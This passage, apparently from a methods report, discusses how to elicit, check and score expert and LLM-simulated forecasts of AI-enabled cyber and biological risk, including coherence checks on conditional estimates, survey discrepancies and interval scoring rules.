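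For firmer evidence, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They gave the simulated panels the scores of many AI agents on three security benchmarks and had them predict a missing score. The two main models' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, but became almost useless on two of the benchmarks when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests. So the models were using the evidence. But on one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent with the missing score was better than every agent whose score the panel was given. Estimating harm from a system more capable than any that exists involves the same kind of extrapolation.

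Agreement within a simulated panel means even less, because its members are hardly independent. In the ransomware study, estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same profile on different models still differed by 4.4, so an organiser learns more from five models than from five profiles on one model.

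Simulated panels are probably best used to find faults in a vignette before experts see it. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, so an organiser could try dozens of wordings and then interview people about the two or three that produced odd results. Simulated panels could also easily supply hundreds of answers for the two-by-two experiment, but those answers would measure how a story affects the model, which may differ from how it affects a virologist.

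### Coherence of published forecasts

After a survey, analysts can check whether its estimates are consistent with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's median risk estimates were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. By the weighted-average rule, a single coherent forecaster with both estimates could give that condition a probability of at most 20%, which would require the risk without the capability to be zero. A forecaster who gave the condition a 10% chance would have to put the risk without it at 0.17%, and one who gave it a 5% chance would have to put that risk at 0.24%.

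These are sensible beliefs for someone who doesn't expect the capability before 2030, as most of the participants didn't. The medians therefore pass the check, but they say little about any individual. Consider three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Risk overall | Risk given the capability | Highest coherent chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| B | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
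| C | 1% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 50% |

The medians of the two risk columns match the survey's and imply a limit of 20%, which is not the limit for any individual forecaster. If forecaster B had given the capability a 15% chance, B's answers would have been incoherent, but a check on the medians would have missed it. Researchers should check each person's answers and let anyone who fails the check revise them.

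### Why a later panel still said 0.3%

OpenAI's o3 model had already met the condition when Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters. If those forecasters had updated as the first survey implied, their median should have been close to 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. Their survey also defined the outcome more broadly, but that should have raised the estimates, so it can't explain the low median.

The behaviour of medians also cannot explain it on its own. If every member of a panel learned that the condition was true and moved to their own conditional estimate, the panel's new median would equal its old conditional median. The later panel had different members, but a random difference in who took part is also unlikely to explain it. At least half of the first survey's 46 experts gave 1.5% or more for the conditional risk, while at most a quarter of the later forecasters gave more than 1%. If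 both groups were random samples from one population whose members had all updated, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

The panels were not random samples, and the institute may have recruited more sceptical people the second time. The larger share of superforecasters doesn't seem to explain the difference, because their answers in the first survey were similar to the experts'. Some of the later forecasters may not have known about o3's result, or may not have thought of it when answering a question that didn't mention it.

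The most plausible explanation is that the first survey's experts had pictured a more capable system than o3, though the published medians can't confirm this. By the time of the later survey, people could use o3 and see its mistakes, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters failed to update.

The institute could find out by surveying the same 68 people again. It could ask each person to estimate the current risk, remind them that AI has met the condition, and then show them their old conditional estimate and ask about any difference. Experts who hadn't heard of o3's result would probably raise their estimate of the current risk after the reminder. Those who had pictured a better system could explain why their old estimate no longer applies.

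### Scoring conditional estimates

Outcomes rarely provide a good test of conditional estimates of rare harm. If the condition is never met, there is nothing to score, and if it is met, the harm will probably not follow, whichever expert is right. If two experts put the chance of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and 1.5% once the condition is met, an epidemic that year would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but a year without one would favour the lower by only 1.012 to 1. It would take almost 250 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

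Intermediate outcomes are more common and arrive sooner, so researchers can score forecasts of those instead.

| Intermediate outcome | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The date on which AI reaches a capability level | The AI specialists' probabilities |
| Novices' success rate in a trial | What people can achieve with the system |
| The number of attacks per gang, or the share that succeed | Single factors in a risk model |
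| Yearly losses from cybercrime | The total damage, from AI and everything else |

The Forecasting Research Institute's recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shows how conditional forecasts of losses might work. Experts predicted the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2026, the medians were $25 billion and $31 billion.

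The 2026 losses will be known long before the pace of AI progress up to 2030, so an analyst will have to wait to learn which of the two forecasts to score. A condition about AI progress during 2026 would have avoided this delay. Even then, the analyst could score only the forecast whose condition occurred, and couldn't test the difference between the two forecasts, which is what a policymaker wants to know.

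The wording of an outcome can also distort a score. The same survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Interviews before the survey might have shown whether forecasters would expect such a case to count.

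Data on real attacks are the most relevant but also the hardest to interpret. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. But AI systems keep improving while the firms collect their figures, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to one capability level. Jackson and colleagues add that sources often disagree widely about the damage from attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore expect trials that measure how much AI helps people to be the least noisy test, and they plan to publish their predictions before such trials begin.

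Experts in these studies often give ranges, which need their own scoring rule. For a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, a common penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. A forecaster who had given a range of 10% to 40% would get a penalty of 30 + 20 × 4.8 = 126. A range of 2% to 60% would get 58, and a range of 3% to 12% would get 9. The rule heavily penalises ranges that miss the result, but it also penalises ranges so wide that they can hardly miss.

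Parry and colleagues scored forecasters in a similar way on the 12 questions about the trial that had known answers, and picked the 15 best. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. An analyst who kept only the best scorers would lose all 17 virologists from a panel on the risk of epidemics. The score measures how well people predicted novices' work in a laboratory, and a virologist who did badly at that may still know more than the others about how an outbreak would spread.
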